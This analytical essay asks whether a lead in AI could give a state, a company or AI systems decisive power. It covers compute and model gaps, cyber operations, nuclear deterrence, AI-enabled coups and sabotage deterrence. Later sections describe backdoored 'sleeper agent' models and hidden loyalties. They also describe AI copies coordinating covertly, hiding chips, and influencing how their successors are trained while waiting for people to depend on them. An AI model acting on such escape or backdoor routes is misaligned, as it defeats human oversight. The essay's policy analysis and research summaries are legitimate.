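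Kokotajlo concludes from military history that, on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. For example, steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and a fighter plane would have easily beaten one built thirty years before it. If technology advanced 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a thirty-year one, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be. A project might keep such a lead because AI companies can survive for years on investors' money without selling their best ideas, and spies and leaks would probably not become 10 to 100 times as effective.

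The historical comparison may overstate the advantage of an AI laboratory in the lead. A country thirty years ahead would have had thirty years' worth of better factories, ships and trained crews, whereas the laboratory might have only the designs. Kokotajlo mentions that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. This is evidence that theft doesn't close a gap immediately, but also that knowing how to build a weapon is very different from having it.

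In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo identified a different mistake in the argument, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the whole field finds 10 important ideas a year, a developer with 10 that nobody else knows is about a year ahead. If the field starts finding 100 ideas a year, those 10 put the developer only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 100 to stay a year ahead.

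Kokotajlo compares the developers to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind that pushes both cars equally provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks greatly.

In the four-to-forty example, the leader's own AI provides all the acceleration. In reality, some would come from published research and from AI models that anyone can rent, which would speed up rivals too. Kokotajlo now thinks that progress spread among many developers makes a decisive advantage unlikely, but that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably still get one. No single company seems to have been that dominant in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute. However,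 a company's share of the relevant research could have been larger than its share of compute.

Christiano, whose views people often cite against the idea that a small lead could become decisive, agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily. Christiano doubts that a smaller group, such as a company, could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government if it could gain control of one.

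### Models that nobody outside can use

A developer can hide more of its acceleration by not releasing its best models. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before outsiders noticed. If progress became ten times faster, a company that held back a model for three months would be hiding progress that would take thirty months at today's pace.

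People outside AI companies largely don't know how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, was better than any public model when only selected partners could use it. But rivals also hold models back, so comparing one company's private model with another's public one exaggerates the first company's lead.

Secrecy also costs a company money. If it stops selling its best AI, it loses revenue it needs to buy chips, and a competitor with a slightly worse model can take its customers, though being the known leader helps a company attract staff and investment. A government could remove the commercial pressure by funding the project itself, which is one reason a decisive lead seems more plausible for a state-backed effort than for an ordinary company.

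### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought describes a way to gain a decisive advantage without a war or a secret project. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. But if AI and robots let an economy turn its output into more workers, growth could speed up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

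where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. An economy that starts larger grows faster from the beginning. Suppose one country produces 60% of the world's output, the other countries together produce 40%, and the two groups don't trade. By the time the leader's economy has grown 100-fold, the rest of the world's has only tripled, and the leader produces 98% of the total.

If countries can trade, the leader needs a larger starting share, more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. The United States alone produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise that to more than half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain would put the American share at about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

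No country can make everything it needs. For example, without trade the United States would have to rediscover how to make ASML's chip-printing machines. Forethought answers that even if breaking off trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its majority and could recover quickly. But the equation behind this answer treats all output as interchangeable, and a country that could not make advanced chips might lose much more than its rivals. The leader's allies might also hesitate to join it, because they could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, any 26 of those 51 could then outgrow the other 25.

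Forethought finds the objection from diffusion most convincing, which is that the leader's technology would spread to other countries. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries instead of making them, which is how Japan and later China grew so quickly. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. AI might direct German workers building robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. That effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

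### How quickly rivals copy

AI developers copy each other in several ways, some of them fast. A team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Forethought thinks that just announcing that model, with a graph showing how extra computing improved its answers, made it much easier to reproduce. Secrets also spread when researchers change jobs and when hackers and spies steal them.

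Distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, is probably the most useful method for a developer short of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that it can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But models much smaller than the original lose a lot of its ability, and distilled models can do better on benchmarks than in general use.

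Copying a model also takes less compute over time. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can match a model once the compute needed has fallen tenfold. If that requirement falls threefold a year, the rival has to wait 25 months. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much faster fall, and its figure of 60-fold a year would cut the wait to under seven months. One respondent gives several reasons for thinking this estimate too high, but also considers threefold too low. The rival could shorten the wait further by getting more chips.

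None of these methods closes a large gap in compute by itself. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully catch up, partly because the leaders copy useful ideas from them too. A rival that understood a new method immediately might still need three months to train a model with it. In that time, a leader advancing at ten times today's pace would make as much progress as now takes 30 months.

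The outcome therefore depends on whether copying speeds up along with research. AI could help rivals reconstruct a method from a few hints or break into a competitor's computers. Leaders could use it to protect their systems and detect distillation. Nobody has good evidence on whether copying or protection would improve faster.

### The gaps today

Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The gap was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leading model.

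The open models were 8 points behind on the Epoch index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. So putting the gap at four months is rather favourable to open models. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the comparison leaves out models that the companies have not released.

Other comparisons put the gap at four to seven months, though it has varied more widely over time. Epoch AI estimates the gap between countries and collects its results for particular skills in *Open-weight models*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports findings from the UK's AI Security Institute.

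| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity (AI Security Institute) | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the gaps are growing. The institute found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed, but *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found open models falling further behind American ones. The gaps between the leading American companies are small and change often. Google DeepMind, for example, recently caught up.

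These figures could be misleading while progress is accelerating. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two measures of a lag. The first is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the second is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Epoch AI's four-month figure is the first kind. In the four-to-forty example, that measure would stay at four months while the difference in ability grew tenfold. The second measure would rise to 40 months if the rival never sped up. A government that wanted early warning should therefore watch the gap in capability as well as the gap in months.

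### The gap in chips

China's shortage of chips is much larger than its lag in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of one of the country's largest AI data centres. It uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combines this with chip sales to estimate the chips inside. The estimated total is equal to about 81,000 H100 chips (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

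Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by then, about 26 times as many. One site is an imperfect measure of a country, and at least two other Chinese sites are probably about as large as Horinger, but the national gap is similar. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

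Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this, partly by renting Nvidia chips abroad and distilling American models. Both became harder in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation more aggressively in September. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes a new American rule from November that requires licences for data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, if they host advanced chips for Chinese users. Forethought thought a leading bloc would need restrictions of this kind, although these ones do not cover most other technology.

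The restrictions could soon widen the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Parekh relays a report that DeepSeek's researchers thought their gap with the best American models could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation became impossible. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, a nine-month gap would equal seven and a half years of progress at today's pace.

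Even that would not automatically make the United States dominant, since China could steal models, find cheaper methods or respond in ways that don't depend on matching American AI. The restrictions also give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips, as experts told AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), but that will take time. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. So if AI research accelerated sharply in 2027 or 2028, China would probably start with far fewer chips. If it happened in the late 2030s, the leader might not have that advantage.

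## From capability to power over rival states and governments

A developer with a lead equal to forty months of progress would have far better AI than its rivals. To conclude that it would also have power over them, the argument must assume that a large enough lead in capability lets its holder overcome people who are trying to resist. Chan and colleagues defend a version of this premise, arguing that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further and predicted that AI as able as people would bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises this as a kind of end-times thinking.

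Better thinking brings power only if someone can act on it and opponents can't undo the result or retaliate. These conditions are much easier to meet when the target is a computer network than when it is a submarine.

### Why more capable AI might not bring power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against the premise in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and in a newsletter of the same name. In their newsletter post *AGI is not a milestone*, they describe capability as a property of an AI system and power as dependent on the system's surroundings. A model may be able to plan a medical experiment, for example, but it can run one only if people give it patients, money and legal permission. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep even a very capable system as a tool because they decide what to connect it to. They expect companies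 to have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

AI as Normal Technology also argues that adoption is slow. Developers must turn a model into a useful product, people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must change. Electricity and computing took decades to get through these stages. The paper gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. A smarter model would not remove such obstacles, because they lie outside the model.

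This is a good argument about economic growth but a weaker one about conflict. An attacker can use AI before the whole economy adopts it, even against a victim that hasn't adopted it at all. A hospital with twenty-year-old software, for example, will be slow to benefit from AI but easy to attack with it. dkalish adds in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the profit motive and US-China rivalry will push AI past some of the obstacles to adoption.

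Some capabilities also bring power directly. People decide which files and machines an AI system may use, but a system that is good enough at hacking can change those permissions itself. Persuasion could work similarly, since anyone who can persuade an official can use the official's authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the fair comparison is with teams of experts who use good tools, and that such teams already forecast almost as well as the available data allows. The forecasting prediction is fairly easy to test.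 If AI began to beat the best teams by a wide margin, it would be more plausible that an AI could outmanoeuvre a government through better planning.

Their position now has an explicit exception. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion would be such a discontinuity. Even then, many of the limits they describe would remain, and these limits vary greatly between routes to power.

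### Cyber operations

Hacking requires fewer physical steps than any other way of attacking a state, but it has seldom decided anything important. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), cyberattacks played a relatively modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected them to play a decisive one. CNAS says this was partly because sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour.

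*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, gives three reasons why states have mostly used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes. Attackers can't confidently predict the effects, complex secrecy rules hinder them, and they have too few experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of experts has been the biggest constraint and is the one AI will ease most.

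AI could greatly increase the labour available for cyber operations. If an operation takes 5,000 hours of expert work, a million AI copies, each doing as much as a person does in an eight-hour day, could supply the labour for 1,600 operations every day. But they would still have to get into networks not connected to the internet and predict how unfamiliar machinery would respond. Attackers have often misjudged the effects of their attacks. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world.

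Models have become much better at expert-level hacking. The security firm Irregular found that frontier models solved almost none of its expert-level challenges until mid-2025 but 60% of them by late that autumn, according to Just Security (2026). *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI agents of April 2026 gave people without special expertise such abilities. In an earlier RAND study, chatbots had given participants no statistically significant help. Wider access makes attacks more likely, but it also makes it harder for one country to keep the ability to itself.

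AI could also look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A serious weakness could let a state read a rival's messages or forge the signatures that computers use to check software updates. The state would still have to intercept the messages or deliver the forged updates, and the advantage would last only until the rival changed its algorithms.

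Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends a lot on who has the better model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker's AI finds each one with probability a, and a defender's AI independently finds and fixes each one with probability d. On average, the attacker can then use 100 × a × (1 − d) flaws.

| Who has strong AI | Attacker finds | Defender fixes | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
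| Neither | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| Both have moderately good AI | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| Only the attacker | 90% | 10% | 81 |
| Only the defender | 10% | 90% | 1 |

When both sides improve equally, the danger rises before it falls. A temporary monopoly makes a much bigger difference. The table overstates defenders' chances in one way, since many organisations take months to install a fix, and understates them in another, since similar models tend to find the same flaws.

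Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, explain that it first restricted Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In June 2026 it extended access to another 150 organisations in fifteen countries. That head start may be short. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has similar models or will have them in slightly less than a year.

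Even a very successful cyberattack doesn't occupy territory, so a state would probably use one to support its armed forces. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress played the American government and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played the Chinese government. In the scenario, the Chinese military had effectively quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence saw signs of coming cyberattacks. A cyberattack that delayed American ships and aircraft for two weeks could be decisive in such a crisis, but only because Chinese forces would already be around the island.

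### Weapons research

AI could help a country invent weapons that its rivals don't understand. MacAskill and Moorhouse list drone swarms, biological weapons, nanotechnology and technologies nobody has thought of yet among the possibilities. Much of the design work is cognitive, and developers can test some of it in simulations. After that, engineers have to build and test prototypes, factories have to mass-produce the weapons, and armed forces have to learn to use them.

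Even with better weapon designs, the leader would still need to build weapons in large numbers, and it is easy to underestimate how many. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester showed that if every weapon on each side can fire at any weapon on the other, a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of their number. By this rule, 100 drones that are each ten times as effective as an ordinary drone would match only about 316 ordinary ones, since 10 × 100² ≈ 316². To match 10,000 ordinary drones, the leader would need about 3,160 of its own. The rule doesn't account for surprise or for a weapon that has no counter.

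*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and six colleagues (2026), likewise recommends that the US military use AI in ways that exploit mass, the advantage of large numbers. If AI makes large numbers of cheap weapons more useful, countries with strong manufacturing will benefit even if their AI models are slightly worse. Automated factories that doubled their output every year could eventually give the leading country both better weapons and more of them, but rivals would have time to see the factories being built.

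Biological weapons need much less manufacturing. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient, so AI could speed up the attack more than the defence. This makes biological weapons a grave danger. But they are a poor way to control other countries, because a virus that spreads easily would also reach the attacker's own people unless the attacker had secretly protected them, and vaccinating a whole country in secret would be extremely difficult.

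### Threats to nuclear deterrents

A state that can still destroy its enemy's cities after being attacked has a strong defence against domination, even if its economy and AI are far behind. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over such a state, the leader in AI would have to find and destroy its weapons, stop its government from sending the order to launch, or shoot down its missiles.

AI could look for mobile launchers in satellite images and for submarines in faint sonar signals, find flaws in command networks, and design better interceptors. But someone would have to place sensors across whole oceans, build large numbers of interceptors, and keep weapons close enough to strike every target at almost the same moment.

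An attacker would also have to destroy nearly all of the weapons at once. Suppose a country hides 50 launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 50 with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, there is a 39% chance that at least one survives.

The chances would not be independent if a single failure could disable the whole force. A cyberattack that blocked every launch order would make the number of launchers irrelevant, so better AI probably threatens deterrence most through command systems. Defenders can reduce this risk with simple measures. British submarines, for example, carry handwritten letters from the prime minister, which hackers can't alter, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

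Defenders can use AI too. Burdette and the other RAND researchers recommend that the US military use it to deceive enemies as well as to field forces in large numbers. A country that can make its decoys look and move like real launchers may be able to hide its weapons even as its enemies get better at searching. It can also build more launchers, which is usually easier than finding them.

A leader with a promising plan for a disarming attack could not rehearse it against the real target. An AI system might predict a 99% chance of success, but the leader would be risking several cities on a prediction nobody had been able to check. This makes a deliberate attack unlikely unless the attacker's advantage is overwhelming.

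Fear of such an attack could be dangerous well before anyone could carry one out. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might put its forces on higher alert or let junior commanders launch without permission. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times as fast, so that it lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had needed to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

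### Economic weight

A much richer country can outspend its rivals without inventing any particular weapon. If its economy is ten times as large as a rival's and it spends 2% of its output on its armed forces, the rival must spend 20% to keep up. The richer country can also threaten to cut other countries off from its markets, chips and AI services. If a country's banks and hospitals depended on foreign AI, losing access would be an emergency.

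This route takes longest, because it requires factories, power stations and new ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that a country's success with a general-purpose technology depends more on how well it uses the technology than on whether it invented it first. They think the real American advantage over China is in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. If so, being a few months ahead in AI research matters less than having companies that can use AI.

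Countries that trail in AI can defend themselves by forming alliances, buying from more than one supplier, and keeping copies of open models, which are only months behind the best ones. These defences would not be enough against an economy that had become a hundred times as large as theirs, but they would make it harder to turn a moderate lead into control over those countries.

A much larger economy also gives a state little leverage over a nuclear-armed government that is willing to let its people suffer. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet decades of sanctions have not made it give up its nuclear weapons.

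### Taking over one's own government

Someone who seizes power in a nuclear-armed state gains control of its nuclear weapons, and so doesn't have to defeat them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or perhaps a single person, take control of a government from within. The group might be a head of state and a few officials, or executives at an AI company.

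Today anyone who wants to seize power needs the cooperation of many people, above all soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems and robots replaced soldiers, police and civil servants and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need these people's consent.

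Fewer participants would also make a plot easier to keep secret. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, its chance of staying secret is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI cuts the number of people to 10, that chance rises to about 82%.

The need for physical work again limits how soon this could happen. AI could take over office work such as reading intercepted messages or planning operations before anyone built enough robots to replace an army. A leader who relied on AI for planning would still need human soldiers, who might refuse orders. But automation could also make a coup harder if a government trained its military AI to obey the law instead of any particular person. The AI might then refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript would. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to set such rules before deploying the systems.

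Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. Someone with access to the training process might secretly train a model to serve them, for example by sabotaging a security system when the model receives a certain signal. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The plotter would need the government to buy and use the model widely, but would not need a visible army.

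Developers can already train some hidden behaviour into a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This trigger is much cruder than a lasting loyalty that a model pursues intelligently in new situations, and the researchers knew what to look for. To protect itself, a government could inspect the training data, restrict who may change it, and buy models from several competing developers so that one corrupted model would not control everything.

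Exclusive access is the simplest of the three dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A few people at a company or in a government might be the only ones with AI that is far better than any human at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Chan and colleagues suggest such a group might use it to persuade key decision-makers. Restricted access can also serve the public, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, but a few people still decide who gets the advantage. GovAI's summary of Chan and colleagues' paper recommends giving citizens and the branches of government their own tools for detecting and contesting unlawful uses of AI.

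A person who staged such a coup would also run a large risk of the AI itself taking power. With few human supporters, they would have to trust it with weapons, surveillance and communications, and would have hardly anyone to help them if it disobeyed.

### AI systems that gain power for themselves

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs might be able to overpower people through numbers alone, even if no single system were vastly more intelligent than a human. Karnofsky estimated that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies shared a goal that conflicted with human interests, they would resemble a large, fast-working population with access to the world's computers.

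Having many copies of an AI helps only if they can work together without being caught. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI agents can already coordinate outside the limits their developer set. Stratfor's *Beyond the Hype of Autonomous AI Breaches* (2026) calls the incident highly significant, though not yet science fiction come true.

AI systems also need chips and electricity, which people control. Agents that secretly took over 15,000 chips, 0.1 per cent of the world's supply, could run the equivalent of roughly 220,000 workers, based on the ratio of workers to chips that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. They would be a formidable hacking organisation, but the owners would probably notice so many expensive chips doing unexplained work and could disconnect those chips. To survive for long, the agents would need many hiding places, income, and people who helped them willingly or were deceived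 into helping.

A more serious possibility is that AI systems would stay inside a company instead of escaping. They could keep doing useful research while influencing how the company trains their successors, and wait until people depended on them for chip factories, weapons and infrastructure. By then, people would have removed the physical obstacles for ordinary commercial or military reasons.

People have some advantages against a large number of copies. A developer can give one copy thousands of simulated opportunities to misbehave and learn how the others are likely to act, unless the model can tell tests from real use. It can also have a different model check the copies' work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are not quite what they want, and that doing so may not be especially difficult. This seems too optimistic for systems that can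 break into the computers their controls run on, though controlling them may still be possible.

Governments would also have to respond under great uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran the exercise four times, and each group had to work out what the attack meant for national security before recommending a response to the president. In a real attack, officials might not know for days whether a foreign state, criminals or the AI itself was responsible, and they might have to decide whether to shut down data centres that important services relied on.

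### Sabotaging a rival's project

States that feared any of these outcomes could try to stop a dangerous project early. In a 2025 paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this possibility. According to the summary in AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten the rivals, so they have a reason to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage may be enough to deter it. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Methods of sabotage range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

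MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to act before the feared event, rather than to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. They therefore have to recognise when a rival's project is about to become dangerous, which would be difficult if a company did not release its best models and progress suddenly sped up.

A simple condition shows why the timing is so hard. Let p be the chance that a project will lead to domination if nobody interferes, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, L the loss from being dominated and C the expected cost of the attack, including the risk of war. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

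p × s × L > C.

If p is 10% and s is 50%, an attack is worthwhile only if domination would be more than 20 times as bad as the expected harm from the attack. Early on, p is low and the threat isn't very believable. By the time p is high, the developer may have spread its work over many data centres, protected them better and copied the model, which would lower s. Destroying a data centre would delay a project but not erase what the researchers had learned.

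A missile strike on the territory of a nuclear-armed state could also start the war it was meant to prevent. This makes covert sabotage more likely, though sabotage that a state can deny is hard to use as a public warning. And both sides might misjudge which actions would provoke an attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics of AI deterrence by arguing that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone calls it a strategy, and governments can only try to make it more stable. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes rivals would stay passive, but it doesn't show that the threat would come in time or that the leader would believe it. Chan and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how deterrence would apply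 during an intelligence explosion, so as to avoid unexpected escalation. They also want governments to develop ways of verifying an agreement to slow down.

Secure nuclear weapons would reduce the need for sabotage. A government that is confident no AI project can disarm it sees little risk in letting a rival's project continue. A leader in AI that wants to avoid sabotage therefore has a good reason not to threaten its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

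### State control over AI companies

A government has much easier ways to stop a company in its own territory. It can ban the company from selling a model, freeze its bank accounts or arrest its employees, and the company depends on large data centres that it can't hide. Having the most capable AI doesn't yet give a company an obvious way to resist, even if that AI can find flaws in every major operating system, as Mythos Preview can.

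But a government can't restrict a model it doesn't know about. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. A ban on selling a model also wouldn't necessarily stop the company from using it for its own research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. The GovAI summary therefore suggests placing auditors inside the leading companies and giving governments a way to shut down high-stakes experiments. A government would also be in a weaker position if its armed forces and intelligence agencies came to depend on a single company's AI, because a shutdown would harm the government too.

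Strong state control also makes some of the other dangers worse. If officials can decide who may use the best models, they can reserve them for themselves. A president planning to stay in power illegally could cite national security to deny those models to courts, legislators and political opponents. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want several institutions to share both access to the most powerful systems and oversight of their use, so that no company or head of government can control them alone.
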